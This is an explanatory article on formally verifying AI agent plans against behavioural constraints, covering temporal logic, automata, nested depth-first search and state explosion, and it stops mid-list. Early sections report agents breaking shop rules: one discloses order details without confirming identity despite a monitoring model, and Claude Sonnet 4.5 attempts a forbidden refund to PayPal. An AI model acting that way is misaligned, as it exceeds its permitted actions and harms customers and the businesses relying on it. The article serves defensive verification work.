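# Formal verification of agent plans: how it works, why it is slow, and what happens when the plan changes

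## What does it mean to verify an agent's plan before deployment?

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to establish whether a system obeys a stated set of rules. To verify an agent's plan, engineers turn the plan into a mathematical description, write the rules in a formal language, and have a computer determine whether any sequence of events the description allows would break a rule. The methods come from work on computer hardware and critical software. *Automated Formal Analysis and Verification* (Křena and Vojnar, 2012) lists Intel, NASA and Airbus among the organisations with specialist groups for formal verification.

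### Agents, plans and constraints

An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes search-and-rescue robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft in which a separate component makes the high-level decisions from explicit beliefs, goals and rules. In many agents of the 2020s, that component is a language model, a neural network trained on text, which picks the next action from a set of tools such as database queries, payments and e-mails. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes such agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, where a wrong step, such as an unauthorised payment or a bad medication recommendation, may be impossible to undo.

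A plan describes which actions an agent may take and in what order. Dantas and colleagues work with the simplest kind, a finite list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, used plans that branch and loop, represented as finite-state automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows. The current state determines which actions are open to the agent, and the action it takes, together with what other agents do, determines the next state. Such a plan need not end, which suits a robot or a service that runs for months. In both cases the plan amounts to the set of action sequences it permits, and verification applies to the whole set.

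A behavioural constraint is a rule that every permitted course of action must obey. One of Gordon's examples is "Never delete a user's file". A rule written in logic is called a "property", and the properties together make up the specification.

That rule concerns a single action, but others concern the order of several actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, take such rules from a benchmark that simulates customer service, in which a shop's agent must confirm who the customer is before it does anything else. In one test case, a customer gave an order number and asked to return a digital camera. The agent opened the order record and disclosed details from it without checking who was asking, even though a second language model was monitoring its output for policy breaches. The agent was allowed to open order records, but only after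 confirming the customer's identity, so a filter that looks at each action in isolation cannot detect the error.

The same shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading language model at the time, attempted the transfer even though its instructions contained the rule. To check a plan against this rule, the plan's description must include the payment method on record as well as the list of actions.

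These are all safety constraints: they forbid something, and a finite record of the agent's actions is enough to show a breach. A response constraint instead requires that some response follow, sooner or later, every time a certain trigger occurs. Gordon illustrates both with two planetary rovers and a lander. One rover collects samples far away and hands them to an intermediary rover, which brings them to the lander. The safety constraint is that the intermediary never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and the response constraint is that whenever the far rover has delivered, the lander eventually receives. The three plans have two, two and three states. Even so, Gordon thinks that most readers would find it difficult or impossible to tell from the diagrams whether the combined plan obeys the two rules. (It does, according to her software.)

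### Testing and verification

Developers usually gain confidence in software by testing it. The textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) describes testing as making a program follow a set of execution paths and comparing its behavior with the specification. A realistic program has too many paths to run them all, so testers run a small subset, and a passing result shows only that they observed no error in that subset.

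Tests may cover only a tiny share of the courses of action a plan permits. A plan with 20 two-way branches in a row, each rejoining before the next, permits 2²⁰ courses, a little over a million. A thousand different test runs cover less than 0.1 per cent of them, and if only one course contains an error, the tests will probably miss it. If the plan also contains a loop that can repeat indefinitely, the number of courses is unlimited.

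Formal verification covers every course that the model allows, where "model" means the mathematical description of the plan and its surroundings, not a language model. The computer can do this because it searches the states that the courses pass through instead of following each course separately. The plan with 20 branching points has about a million courses but only 61 states: 20 forks, two branches after each, and an end. A search through a finite number of states finishes, however many courses run through them.

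The drawback is that formal verification checks a model rather than the agent itself. Testing runs the actual program, and Baier and Katoen consider its main advantage to be that it works on all sorts of software. Fisher and colleagues would therefore use formal verification for an agent's high-level decisions, which involve a limited number of distinct situations, and mathematical analysis, simulation and real-world trials for the control systems and hardware underneath. They verify the agent's choices, given what it believes, but not the effects of those choices in the world.

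Dantas and colleagues distinguish verification before, during and after execution. Only verification before execution lets people reject or revise a whole plan before any of it takes effect, but it requires the whole plan to exist by then. This limits its use for agents that decide on each step only after seeing the result of the last.

### The question and its possible answers

The standard question is whether plan *S* satisfies property *P*, written *S* ⊨ *P*. Gordon defines *S* ⊨ *P* as true if and only if *P* is true of every action sequence that *S* permits, so a plan fails if even one sequence among millions violates *P*.

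A "yes" means that no permitted course of action breaks the property, but the plan may still be bad in other ways. As Baier and Katoen put it, correctness is always relative to a specification, so the check does not cover dangers left out of the specification.

When the answer is no, the verifier usually gives a counterexample, which is a course of action that the plan allows and that breaks the constraint. For the rule about confirming identity, a short counterexample might be that a message arrives with an order number, and the agent opens the record and replies with the details. In a textbook chapter on model checking, Merz (2008) attributes much of the method's practical success to counterexamples, because they help people find out why a design failed.

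The remaining possibility is that the computer runs out of time or memory before reaching a verdict. Merz notes that these limits can restrict engineers to verifying an approximate model of the system, and a positive result for that model does not guarantee that the system itself is correct.

How much one can trust a verdict also depends on the method. Křena and Vojnar call a method sound if every system it declares correct meets its specification, and complete if it raises no false alarms. Developers sometimes give up soundness for speed. The tool may still find important errors, often different from those that testing finds, but finding none does not prove that the system is correct.

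### The main families of method

Model checking automatically searches all the states a model can reach to determine whether the property holds. If it finds a violation, it returns the offending course of action as a counterexample.

In theorem proving, a person or a program writes a proof that the plan obeys the constraint, and a machine checks every step. The approach is very general but often hard to use. Křena and Vojnar point out that when an attempt fails, the user may not know whether the system is faulty or the proof needed more ingenuity.

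Static analysis inspects a program or workflow without running it, for instance by looking for known error patterns or tracing how information moves through it. It can handle tens of millions of lines of code and often needs no model of the environment, but it may raise a vast number of false alarms.

These families overlap, and some tools for agents fit more than one. *Agentproof* (2026) describes software for workflows that developers have defined in advance as a graph of steps. The software checks the graph for structural defects, such as dead ends. It can also check the order of steps, such as whether the workflow can reach a destructive tool or whether a human must review something between two sensitive actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) starts from a plan that a language model has just generated. The system extracts requirements from the user's request, expresses them in temporal logic, a formal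 language for statements about the order of events, and verifies the plan against them before execution. Temporal logic is the most common formal basis for this kind of work. Dantas and colleagues found it in 13 of their 38 studies, compared with four each for theorem proving and for methods based on graphs and automata.

### Where the problem came from

The wish to hold agents to such rules, and to do so quickly enough to be useful, goes back at least to Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steam roller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free disk space deletes irreplaceable documents that have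 no backup. Weld and Etzioni argued that before releasing such agents, people need "some credible and computationally tractable means of making them obey Asimov's First Law".

Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent prove, in a general temporal logic, that each action was harmless before taking it. They called the idea elegant but rejected it as computationally intractable. Giving the agent a numerical measure of harm seemed little better, because it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They instead restricted what a constraint could express. Their central constraint, dont-disturb(*C*), forbids the agent from making a condition *C* false. A sequence of actions satisfies it if, after every action, *C* still holds for each object for which it held at the start. The agent is therefore responsible only for violations it causes. For example, if the condition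 is that a user's files stay private and one was already public, the agent does not have to hide that file. If a plan leaves the order of some actions open, every ordering consistent with the plan must satisfy the constraint.

The planning program applies the test while it builds the plan. For example, a constraint might require that every file either exist or have a copy on tape. If a possible step deletes *paper.tex*, the program works out that the deletion would break the constraint when there is no copy on tape. It can then add a step that makes the copy, or reject the deletion and search for another way to free space. Each test is quick, taking time that grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to predict how many plans the program would have to explore, and conceded that in some cases it might search much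 deeper or never halt. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about its starting point, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have fully predictable effects, but hardly any of this is true of an agent that deals with customers.

Six years later, Gordon extended the call to agents that learn. She wanted them to be adaptive, predictable and timely, but observed that these aims seem to conflict. An agent that adapts its plan becomes harder to predict. Formal verification can restore predictability, but it takes time, and an agent in the field may not have much. She proposed verifying the plan before fielding the agent and again after every adaptation, and looking for ways to make the repeat check faster or unnecessary.

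### Where the time goes

Part of the time goes into writing the specification and the model. Someone has to turn "confirm the user's identity first" into an exact statement about named actions and data, then describe the plan and the parts of its environment that the rule depends on. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the bottleneck for agents built on language models. Křena and Vojnar warn that modelling a system's environment by hand can take a lot of work and can also hide errors if the modeller unknowingly rules them out.

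A computer may finish the check in a fraction of a second or take too long for the check to be practical. According to Gordon, the time needed to check rules about how several agents behave together grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even a single agent's plan can have too many states to search.

A verification result applies only to the plan, model and specification that were checked. A new tool, a revised refund policy or a change the agent makes to its own plan can each put an earlier positive result in doubt, so the verification has to be repeated. This may be only a nuisance for a workflow that its developers revise twice a year, but an agent that changes its plan while working must either pause for a new result or continue without one.

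## How does a machine check a plan against a constraint?

A model checker turns both the plan and the constraint into automata. Once they have the same form, it can combine them and search the result for a course of action that the plan allows but the constraint forbids.

### Plans as automata

In an automaton plan, each arrow between states is labeled with an action, and one or more states are initial. The plan permits a sequence of actions if some path from an initial state has those labels in that order.

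The following refund plan is small enough to check by hand. It is for a shop's agent that handles one request at a time, and its only initial state is READY.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| READY | request | CHECKING |
| CHECKING | recheck | CHECKING |
| CHECKING | refuse | READY |
| CHECKING | approve | APPROVED |
| APPROVED | pay | PAID |
| PAID | close | READY |

The customer makes the request, and the agent does everything else. One permitted sequence begins request, recheck, approve, pay, close, request, refuse.

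In CHECKING the agent can take any of three actions, and the plan does not specify how it chooses. Gordon leaves this out of her plans because it does not affect rules about which sequences of actions are correct. A proof about the refund plan therefore holds whether a fixed rule or a language model makes the decision, as long as the agent follows the plan's arrows. The proof does not show that the agent approves the right claims.

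Gordon also requires a plan to be complete, meaning that it has a next state for every action that others might take. The refund plan is incomplete because it has no arrow for a second request that arrives during CHECKING. The model assumes that new requests wait until the agent is back in READY, and the shop's software must enforce this.

In plans for several agents, one agent's transition between states can depend on what the others do. In Gordon's example, the lander moves from transmitting to pausing only if it chooses to pause while the intermediary rover is receiving.

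### Constraints in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a single sequence of steps, and an LTL formula is true or false at each step. Each step in the refund plan is one action, so "pay" is true at a step if the agent pays at that step. The definitions below follow Kupferman and Vardi's *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2010), with the usual symbols for "always" and "eventually", which many papers write as G and F.

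| Formula | Reading | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the following step |
| ◇p | eventually p | p is true at this step or a later one |
| □p | always p | p is true at this step and every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at this step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that |
| p V q | p releases q | q stays true up to and including the first step at which p is true, or forever if p never is |

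As in ordinary logic, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". A sequence satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step.

Two constraints apply to the refund plan. C1 is the rule that after any request there is no pay until an approve:

C1 = □(request → (approve V ¬pay))

The formula ¬pay U approve forbids payment before approval, but it also requires that approval eventually come. An agent that refused every request would therefore break the rule, even though it never paid anyone. The operator V can express the rule without this requirement.

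C2 is the rule that every request eventually leads to a payment or a refusal:

C2 = □(request → ◇(pay ∨ refuse))

C1 is a safety constraint. Kupferman and Vardi define this as a constraint for which every violating sequence starts with a bad prefix, meaning a finite sequence that violates the constraint however it continues. For C1, "request, pay" is a bad prefix because no later approve can undo the payment.

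The simplest safety constraints are invariances, of the form □¬p, such as Gordon's rule that the intermediary rover never delivers while the lander transmits. To check an invariance, her software visits every action reachable from an initial state and compares it with the forbidden action p. This check is not enough for C1, because whether paying is right depends on what came before.

C2 is a response constraint, of the form □(p → ◇q). It has no bad prefixes, so only an infinite sequence can violate it. Even after a request and a thousand rechecks, the agent can still satisfy C2 by refusing the claim.

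### Searching for a violation

The automata method goes back to Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, who showed that for any temporal formula one can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it. Courcoubetis, Vardi and colleagues, in *Memory Efficient Algorithms for the Verification of Temporal Properties*, divide the check into three steps:

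1. Negate the constraint, and build an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that break it.
2. Form the product of that automaton with the plan.
3. Determine whether the product accepts any sequence.

If the product accepts nothing, the plan satisfies the constraint. If it accepts a sequence, that sequence is a counterexample.

Negating the constraint turns a claim about all sequences into a search for one that violates it. Let L(S) be the set of sequences that plan S permits and L(P) the set that satisfy constraint P. The plan is correct if L(S) ⊆ L(P), or equivalently, if L(S) and L(¬P) have no sequence in common. Negating the formula is better than negating the finished automaton because it adds only one symbol, whereas an automaton that accepts the opposite set of infinite sequences can be exponentially larger than the original, as Vardi explains in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach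 to Linear Temporal Logic*.

The negation of C1 is

¬C1 = ◇(request ∧ (¬approve U pay))

An automaton with three states, starting in state 0, can detect whether a payment ever follows a request with no approval in between.

| State | Meaning | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no request since the last approve | request → 1; any other action → 0 |
| 1 | a request since the last approve | approve → 0; pay → 2; any other action → 1 |
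| 2 | violation | any action → 2 |

Writing the automaton out shows what C1 covers. A refusal leaves the automaton in state 1, so the ban on paying continues into the next request. Two payments in a row after one approval would leave it in state 0, so C1 does not forbid paying twice. The refund plan happens to have no arrow that allows a second payment, but a shop worried about double payments would need a separate constraint to prevent them.

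A state of the product is a pair of one plan state and one automaton state. The product moves from one pair to another on an action only if both parts can make that move. Four plan states and three automaton states give 12 pairs, of which the search reaches five, starting from (READY, 0):

| From | Action | To |
|---|---|---|
| (READY, 0) | request | (CHECKING, 1) |
| (CHECKING, 1) | recheck | (CHECKING, 1) |
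| (CHECKING, 1) | refuse | (READY, 1) |
| (CHECKING, 1) | approve | (APPROVED, 0) |
| (READY, 1) | request | (CHECKING, 1) |
| (APPROVED, 0) | pay | (PAID, 0) |
| (PAID, 0) | close | (READY, 0) |

None of these pairs contains state 2, so C1 holds for every sequence the plan permits. If a developer later adds a shortcut for loyal customers, an arrow from CHECKING to PAID on pay, the search goes from (CHECKING, 1) to (PAID, 2) and returns the counterexample "request, pay".

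The product also serves to combine the plans of several agents, and there the number of states multiplies with every agent added.

For C1 it was easy to write down an automaton that recognises every bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi show that for LTL safety formulas in general, the size of such an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They avoid most of this growth by requiring the automaton to catch at least one bad prefix of every violating sequence, but not necessarily the shortest. For naturally written safety formulas, this automaton is no harder to build than the one for the general method. The formulas for which it is harder contain some redundancy. For example, the second half of □(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)) requires q to be both true and false at the next step, which is impossible, so the formula is equivalent to □p.

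### When only an infinite sequence breaks the rule

No finite sequence can violate C2, so searching for a single bad state cannot show whether a plan satisfies it. The automaton for the negation of C2 has to accept or reject infinite sequences, which have no last state. A Büchi automaton marks some states as accepting, and it accepts an infinite sequence if some run on that sequence visits an accepting state infinitely often. Acceptance here means a violation, so Gordon calls the accepting states "bad". The automaton for ¬C1 also works as a Büchi automaton if state 2 is accepting, because a run that enters state 2 stays there forever.

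The negation of C2 is

¬C2 = ◇(request ∧ □¬(pay ∨ refuse))

This describes a request after which the agent never pays or refuses. A two-state Büchi automaton that starts in state a accepts the sequences that contain such a request.

| State | Accepting? | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| a | no | any action → a; request may also → b |
| b | yes | any action except pay and refuse → b |

On a request, the automaton can stay in state a or move to state b. Moving to b is a guess that this request will never be answered. If a pay or refuse follows, b has no arrow for it, so that run ends. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one run is accepting, so one unanswered request is enough for it to accept.

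No automaton without such guesses can check C2 correctly. Suppose there were one. Given a request followed by endless rechecks, which breaks C2, it would have to reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. Now let the agent refuse at that point, and let another request and more rechecks follow. If these rechecks go on forever, the sequence again breaks C2, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeating this endlessly produces a sequence in which the agent answers every request but the automaton still visits accepting states infinitely often, so it would report a violation where there is none. Vardi gives the original argument for sequences of zeros and ones.

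This is a practical problem for Gordon, whose software needs deterministic automata, in which each action leads to only one next state. She therefore checks only whether the first trigger in each sequence gets a response. This rule is weaker in general, but she found it equivalent to the full one in all her experiments. It would also be enough for the refund plan, because every request starts from READY and so has the same possible continuations as the first.

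The product of the refund plan with this automaton has eight pairs, six of them reachable from (READY, a). The four pairs that contain a simply follow the plan. On a request, the product can also move from (READY, a) to (CHECKING, b), where three actions would normally be possible:

- refuse has no move, because b does not allow it;
- approve leads to (APPROVED, b), a dead end, because the plan allows only pay there and b does not;
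- recheck leads back to (CHECKING, b).

The recheck arrow is a loop through an accepting state, and the agent can repeat it forever, so C2 fails. The counterexample is a request followed by endless rechecks.

The checker only needs to look for an accepting state that can be reached from the start and then reached again from itself. The product has finitely many states, so a run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them more than once, and the path between two of those visits is a loop. Conversely, if a reachable loop contains an accepting state, a run can repeat it forever and visit that state infinitely often.

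### Nested depth-first search

Searching for a loop separately from each accepting state may explore the same states many times. Courcoubetis and colleagues devised nested depth-first search to avoid this repetition. A first search, blue, explores the product. Whenever it is about to backtrack from an accepting state, a second search, red, looks for a way back to it. The algorithm below is simplified from *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* (Gaiser and Schwoon, 2009). All states start white, and the check begins by calling blue on the initial state.

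```
blue(s):
    colour s cyan              (s is on the current path)
    for each successor t of s:
        if t is white: blue(t)
    if s is accepting:
        red(s)
        colour s red
    else:
        colour s blue

red(s):
    for each successor t of s:
        if t is cyan: report a counterexample and stop
        if t is blue:
            colour t red
            red(t)
```

Cyan states lie on the blue search's current path, so each of them leads to the accepting state where the red search began. If the red search reaches a cyan state, its path there and the blue path back to the accepting state form the loop.

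For C2, suppose the blue search first explores the pairs containing a. None of them is accepting, so no red search starts. The blue search then enters (CHECKING, b) and continues to the dead end (APPROVED, b), where a red search finds no successors. The blue search returns to (CHECKING, b), has no untried arrows left, and starts another red search there. The recheck arrow leads straight back to (CHECKING, b), which is still cyan, so the algorithm reports the loop.

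The red search from a state starts only after the blue search has explored everything beyond that state. Gaiser and Schwoon prove that, because of this order, a state marked by a completed red search never lies on the loop of a counterexample, so later red searches can skip it. Each search therefore visits a state at most once, and the running time is proportional to the size of the product. The colours take two bits of memory per state.

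The computer can work out the successors of each pair when it reaches that pair, so it does not have to build the whole product in advance. It can stop at the first loop it finds, but if there is no loop, it has to explore every reachable pair.

Gaiser and Schwoon also point out that the algorithm tends to return long counterexamples, which are harder for people to read, and that the blue search may pass through an entire violating loop without detecting it. The version in Laarman and van de Pol (2011), *Variations on Multi-Core Nested Depth-First Search*, catches some loops earlier because its blue search reports a violation if it meets a cyan state and either end of the arrow is accepting. On the refund plan, this would catch the recheck loop before the red search from (CHECKING, b) began. Gaiser and Schwoon recommended replacing nested search with algorithms that identify whole groups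 of mutually reachable states. Their best algorithm was about 33 per cent faster on average than the nested search then used in Spin, a well-known model checker.

### Two ways to deal with the endless recheck

The shop has two obvious ways to make C2 hold. One is to delete recheck from the plan. (CHECKING, b) then leads only to the dead end (APPROVED, b), so the product has no loop through an accepting state and C2 holds. C1 still holds, since every sequence the shorter plan permits was already possible under the longer one. However, the agent must now decide after a single check. If the payment records are briefly unavailable, it may have to refuse a claim that a second check would have settled. As a compromise, the shop could allow, say, three rechecks, with a separate state for each to keep track of how many have been used.

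Alternatively, the shop can keep recheck and assume that rechecking always ends. This is a fairness assumption, which excludes from the check certain infinite sequences that are assumed not to happen in practice. In LTL it is written □◇¬recheck, meaning that the agent infinitely often does something other than recheck. The only loop through an accepting state consists entirely of rechecks, so the assumption rules it out and C2 holds.

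The assumption makes the search larger. A loop now counts as a violation only if it contains both a pair with b and a pair whose plan state is not CHECKING. The ordinary product is not designed to track both conditions, because a run may meet each infinitely often but never both at once. Courcoubetis and colleagues solve this by making a copy of the product for each condition. The run switches from the first copy to the second when it meets the first condition, and back when it meets the second, so a run that switches forever meets both infinitely often. Two conditions double the refund plan's product from 8 possible pairs to 16, and *k* conditions would make it *k* times as large. Gaiser and Schwoon knew of no nested search that avoids this growth altogether, although some algorithms based on groups of mutually reachable states do.

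More importantly, the verdict now depends on the assumption. Nothing in the plan makes the agent stop rechecking. If a broken database keeps it in CHECKING forever, the customer never gets an answer, even though the proof contains no mistake. The assumption also sets no deadline, so it would allow a million rechecks. Someone would have to enforce the assumption with a limit on rechecking in the agent's software.

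The calculations below use the plan without recheck, which has four states and five arrows. From here on, "the refund plan" means this version.

### Checking a finite list of actions

Some agents write their plan as a finite list of steps. Such plans can be checked with LTL on finite traces, a variant of the logic in which a trace is a finite sequence of steps. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), whose system *NeuroSTAR* translates plain-language rules into this variant, point out that it has the same formulas as ordinary LTL but gives them different meanings. "Always p" means that p is true until the end of the list, and "eventually p" means that p becomes true before the list ends. X p requires a next step, so it is false at the last one. Under the definitions in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), removing the limit on the length of the sequence turns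 the finite version into ordinary LTL.

The difference can be drastic. Saha and colleagues give the example

p ∧ □(p → (X ¬p ∧ X X p))

On infinite sequences, this formula means that p is true at every other step. No finite sequence satisfies it, because every p requires another p two steps later.

Response constraints also change when a plan is read as a finite list. The list "request, approve" breaks C2 because it ends before the agent has paid or refused. The same two actions don't break C2 if they begin an infinite sequence, since a payment can still follow. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) contains a similar case. The finite reading is right if the list covers the whole job. If the agent writes only the first few steps and plans the rest later, a check may fail just because the response belongs to a later list.

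The end of the list can also cause violations that are easy to overlook. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) considers a delivery agent that must eventually serve every request and must charge at the step right after a low-battery reading. In one trace, the agent receives a request at each of two steps, never delivers, and has a low battery at the second. The low battery alone guarantees a violation, because there is no third step in which to charge. The paper's method finds such sufficient reasons, as well as minimal sets of changes that would make the trace comply. One such set adds a delivery at the first step and removes both the request and the low-battery reading at the second. An engineer can exempt the last step by writing the charging rule with "weak next", a variant of X that is true when no next step exists.

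Finite lists are easy to check because they need no Büchi automaton. Every formula of the finite logic has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it, as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) explains. The automaton for C2 needs only two states, "nothing open" and "request open". A request moves it to "request open", a pay or refuse moves it to "nothing open", and other actions leave the state unchanged. The computer feeds the list through the automaton one action at a time, so a list of *n* actions takes *n* moves. The list passes if the automaton ends in "nothing open". "Request, approve, pay, close" passes, but "request, refuse, request" fails because the second request is still open.

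If a plan branches but always ends, the computer again forms the product of the plan with the automaton for the negated constraint. It then looks for a reachable pair in which the plan has finished and the automaton is in an accepting state. Searching for such a bad state is enough even for a response constraint, because every sequence the plan permits has a last step, where the computer can tell whether the response came.

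## Why does the check take so long?

A check is fast if the plan is a fixed list of actions and the effect of each action is known in advance. There is then only one course of events to examine, so the checking time is roughly proportional to the length of the list.

Longer plans with some structure can also be quick to check. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) reports checking times for behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's tasks and tests in a tree. A tree with 20,000 nodes had only 19,996 reachable states, and the model checker took 32 seconds. This was about four times as long as for a tree half the size, but still practical.

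The trouble starts when additions to the model multiply the number of states.

### Branching, data and an unpredictable environment

The plan with 20 two-way branches has only 61 states because nothing later depends on which branch the agent took. If the agent records its choice at every fork and a constraint refers to these records, two courses that reach the same point with different records are in different states. Each fork then doubles the number of possible records, so the plan has 4,194,301 states instead of 61.

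Data values also multiply the number of states. Suppose the model of the refund plan must include three payment methods, whether the customer has a gift card, and 100 refund amounts. Each of the four plan states can then occur in 3 × 2 × 100 = 600 versions, for a total of 2,400 states.

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) measured how extra variables affect the time it takes to check protocols that let a group of agents agree on a value even if some of them fail. Adding a variable that held a count slowed the check considerably, and the checker timed out at a smaller number of agents. Adding a second variable for the previous count reduced the largest group it could check by one more agent.

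An unpredictable environment adds branches that the agent does not choose. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes checking a program that steers a satellite into its place in a formation. Each time the agent acted, the checker tried every combination of sensor reports and messages that the agent might receive next. With *m* independent yes/no reports, there are 2ᵐ combinations after every action. The product of the program and the property grew from 33 states when no thruster could fail to 16,609 when any of three could, although the property was also slightly different.

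Some of these combinations may be impossible in reality. In a cruise-control example from the same work, the checker explored cases in which the driver was braking and accelerating at once, though Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor might report this. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* accepts the larger search because the result then holds whatever information the agent receives, and nobody has to model the outside world in detail. The unlikely combinations also exposed cases that testing had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, and the developers added rules to handle them.

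### Several agents at once

Suppose a shop runs *n* copies of the refund plan side by side, with one copy acting at a time. Each copy can be in any of its four states whatever the others are doing, so the combined model has 4ⁿ states. The figures in the table are for a computer that explores a million states a second and stores each in 16 bytes.

| Copies | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
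| 10 | 1,048,576 | about 1 second | 17 megabytes |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days | 18 terabytes |
| 30 | about 1.2 quintillion | about 36,500 years | 18 million terabytes |

This exponential growth is called state explosion. Faster hardware helps very little, because a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only five more copies in the same time. The assumed speed is also optimistic, because the search has to follow every arrow out of each state. The refund plan has five arrows for four states, so 20 copies have an average of 25 arrows out of each combined state, or about 27 trillion in all.

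If the copies never affect each other and a rule concerns only one request, the shop can check a single copy. It needs the combined model when something connects the copies, for example if they all pay from one account that must never be overdrawn. The account balance is then another variable that multiplies the number of possible states.

The number of reachable combinations also depends on timing. In Gordon's model, all agents act at every step. If all the refund plans started in READY and moved together like this, every copy would be in READY or APPROVED after an even number of steps, and in CHECKING or PAID after an odd number. Only 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations would be reachable for n copies, which for 20 copies is about 2.1 million instead of 1.1 trillion. But real customers send their requests at different times, so one may still be waiting for a decision when another has already received the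 money. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the checker for the satellite program, therefore treats the choice of which agent runs next as another branching point, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains.

A system with a huge number of states can sometimes still be checked. Gordon cites one with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994, using techniques that avoid visiting the states one by one. She adds that many such techniques have restricted uses and few are fully automatic.

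### Long formulas

The constraint also adds states, because the checker combines the constraint's automaton with the plan. The automaton for the negation of C2 has only two states, but formulas often get longer when engineers write down their assumptions about the environment.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wanted to prove that the satellite would eventually believe it was holding its position. The proof depended on four assumptions: that the agent receives a plan when it asks for one, that carrying out the plan brings it to its position, that switching fuel lines repairs a broken thruster, and that a broken thruster never forces it to abort. Each assumption is about what happens after a trigger, so the automaton may need separate states for whether the trigger has occurred. Four assumptions give up to 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The last two apply to each thruster separately, so covering three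 thrusters takes eight assumptions and up to 256 combinations.

Automatically translating a property into an automaton can also produce many more states than necessary. In one study, researchers could not build the automaton for three thrusters in a reasonable time, so they checked the property with only one thruster able to fail.

Rules that cover every item in a set can also become long. AJPF's property language has no way to express "every square", so the squares had to be listed one by one. For a search robot on a three-by-three grid, the rule that it eventually visits every square contained nine separate "eventually" clauses. A 30-by-30 grid would need 900.

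### Finding a violation and proving that there is none

The table for *n* copies gives times for a complete search, but a search may find a fault much sooner. Suppose one of 20 refund plans contains the shortcut for loyal customers. A breadth-first search examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, so it finds the two-action violation of C1 within the first 250 combinations. A depth-first search may take longer because it can follow other actions a long way before it tries the faulty one.

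After the developer removes the shortcut, the computer must check every reachable combination, more than a trillion in total, to show that no violation remains.

A short running time may mean only that the check failed early. *Verse* (2026), which covers agents moving through continuous space, reports an unsafe scenario in which the check stopped at the first failure, after four states. With a slightly noisy sensor, the check stopped in the first state.

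### What the complexity results measure

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Results for plan checking can seem to contradict each other because they describe growth relative to different inputs.

Dantas and colleagues give the running time of the check for LTL and a single agent as |*M*| · 2^O(|φ|). Here |*M*| is the size of the model with all its states and arrows written out, |φ| is the length of the formula, and the O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Doubling the size of the model about doubles the time, while the time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Most constraints are short, so in practice the size of the model usually matters more.

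LTL checking is PSPACE-complete when both the graph and the formula count as input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long the computation takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. LTL checking is in PSPACE because a computer can search for a violating loop while storing only a few pairs of the product at a time and recomputing the others when needed. It is among the hardest because a long formula can describe, step by step, how a computer with limited memory works. A method that checked every formula quickly could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

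Engineers rarely write out the graph, however. They describe the agents and variables, and software derives the graph from that description. A description of *n* refund plans lists 4*n* states and 5*n* arrows, but the graph has 4ⁿ states, one for each combination of the plans' states. An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description.

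This difficulty remains even when the formula is short. Dantas and colleagues cite a result by Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000) for CTL and CTL\*, two temporal logics in which time can branch. When only the model counts as input, checking one agent takes polynomial time, but checking several agents together is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. Even "never pay" can be this hard to check, because small automata that react to each other can together simulate a computer with limited memory, and the check must then determine whether that computer ever reaches a certain state. The refund plans in the table are much simpler because they do not react to each other.

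Even a fixed list of actions can be hard to check if it must obey the constraint from every possible starting state. With 30 unknown yes/no facts, there are 2³⁰ starting states, or just over a billion, and trying them all means running through the list that many times. But if someone names a starting state from which the plan fails, a single run confirms the failure. Problems for which a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "no" answer form the class coNP.

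This problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in that class, if the actions are deterministic, their effects are quick to compute, and those effects can depend on the current state. To see why, take any puzzle that asks for a set of true/false values meeting a list of conditions, and build a plan from it:

1. Let the unknown facts at the start be the values in the puzzle.
2. For each condition, add an action that marks the condition as met if the facts satisfy it.
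3. End with an action that raises an alarm if every condition has a mark.

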